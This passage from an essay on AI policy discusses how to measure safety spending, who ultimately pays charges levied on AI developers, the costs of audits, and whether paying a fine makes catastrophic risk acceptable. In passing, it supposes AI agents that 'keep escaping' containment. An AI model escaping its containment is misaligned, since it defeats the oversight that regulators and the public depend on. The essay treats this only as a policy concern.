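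Even an honestly reported figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret. Some safety work also makes products easier to sell, so a company could count the same salary as safety research or as product development. Its accounts may include both in a single total for research. The share of computing power used for safety leaves out salaries, and neither measure includes the income a company loses by delaying a model, which could be its largest safety cost. A developer that loses income by pausing for a month may do more for the public than one that spends the same amount on a safety team and ignores its advice.

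Regulators could require every large developer to report these costs separately, using the same definitions, and have an auditor check them. Regulators should still judge a company mainly by results, such as whether its agents keep escaping, rather than by the size of its safety budget.

### Who bears the cost in the end?

A company that receives a bill may pass the cost on to its customers by raising prices, to its staff by paying them less, or to its investors by leaving them with a smaller return. If OpenAI passed a $1 billion annual charge on to 100 million paying users, each would pay $10 more a year. It might not be able to, because some users would switch to a cheaper rival. Its investors would then bear most of the charge. If every developer faced the same charge, they could all raise their prices more easily.

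Developers can pass part of their charge on to customers, which blurs the division between the groups in the invented budget. Developers might owe $14 billion under the contribution principle, recover $6 billion from customers, and so bear only $8 billion. A charge that rises with the danger may still encourage safety, because it makes riskier systems more expensive and gives customers a reason to buy safer ones. A flat charge on revenue would not have this effect, because a careful company would pay as much as a reckless one with the same sales.

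Audits pose a different problem because their cost depends only partly on a company's size. A frontier developer could easily afford a $5 million audit, but the same bill might close a small firm. California's revenue threshold protects small firms, and that is sensible as long as their systems aren't dangerous. But a small company whose system could kill millions of people should be audited even if it has few customers.

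### Does paying make the risk permissible?

A developer that has paid its share may feel that it has bought the right to carry on. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes something like this in Israeli day-care centres. After some centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could pay for. AI companies may respond differently from parents, and a large enough fine would presumably have worked. But the study shows why regulators should make clear that paying a fine for weak containment doesn't entitle a company to leave it weak.

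Spending on safety can help justify a system only by reducing the risk. Suppose a company spends $2 billion and lowers the chance that its system kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%. The remaining risk amounts to 72 million expected deaths, and the $2 billion does not excuse it. The money went to engineers and auditors, not to the people at risk, who never agreed to bear that risk for money.

The company might instead pay to reduce some other danger by as much as its system adds, as some airlines pay to plant trees to offset their emissions. Each person's total risk would then stay the same, but Unruh's ambulance case suggests that this doesn't cancel the objection to the new danger. The company could also pay for the reduction without building the system, which would leave everyone safer. If it replies that it can afford the payment only by selling the system, it is relying on the careful entrant's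 defence, which fails if nobody ends up safer.
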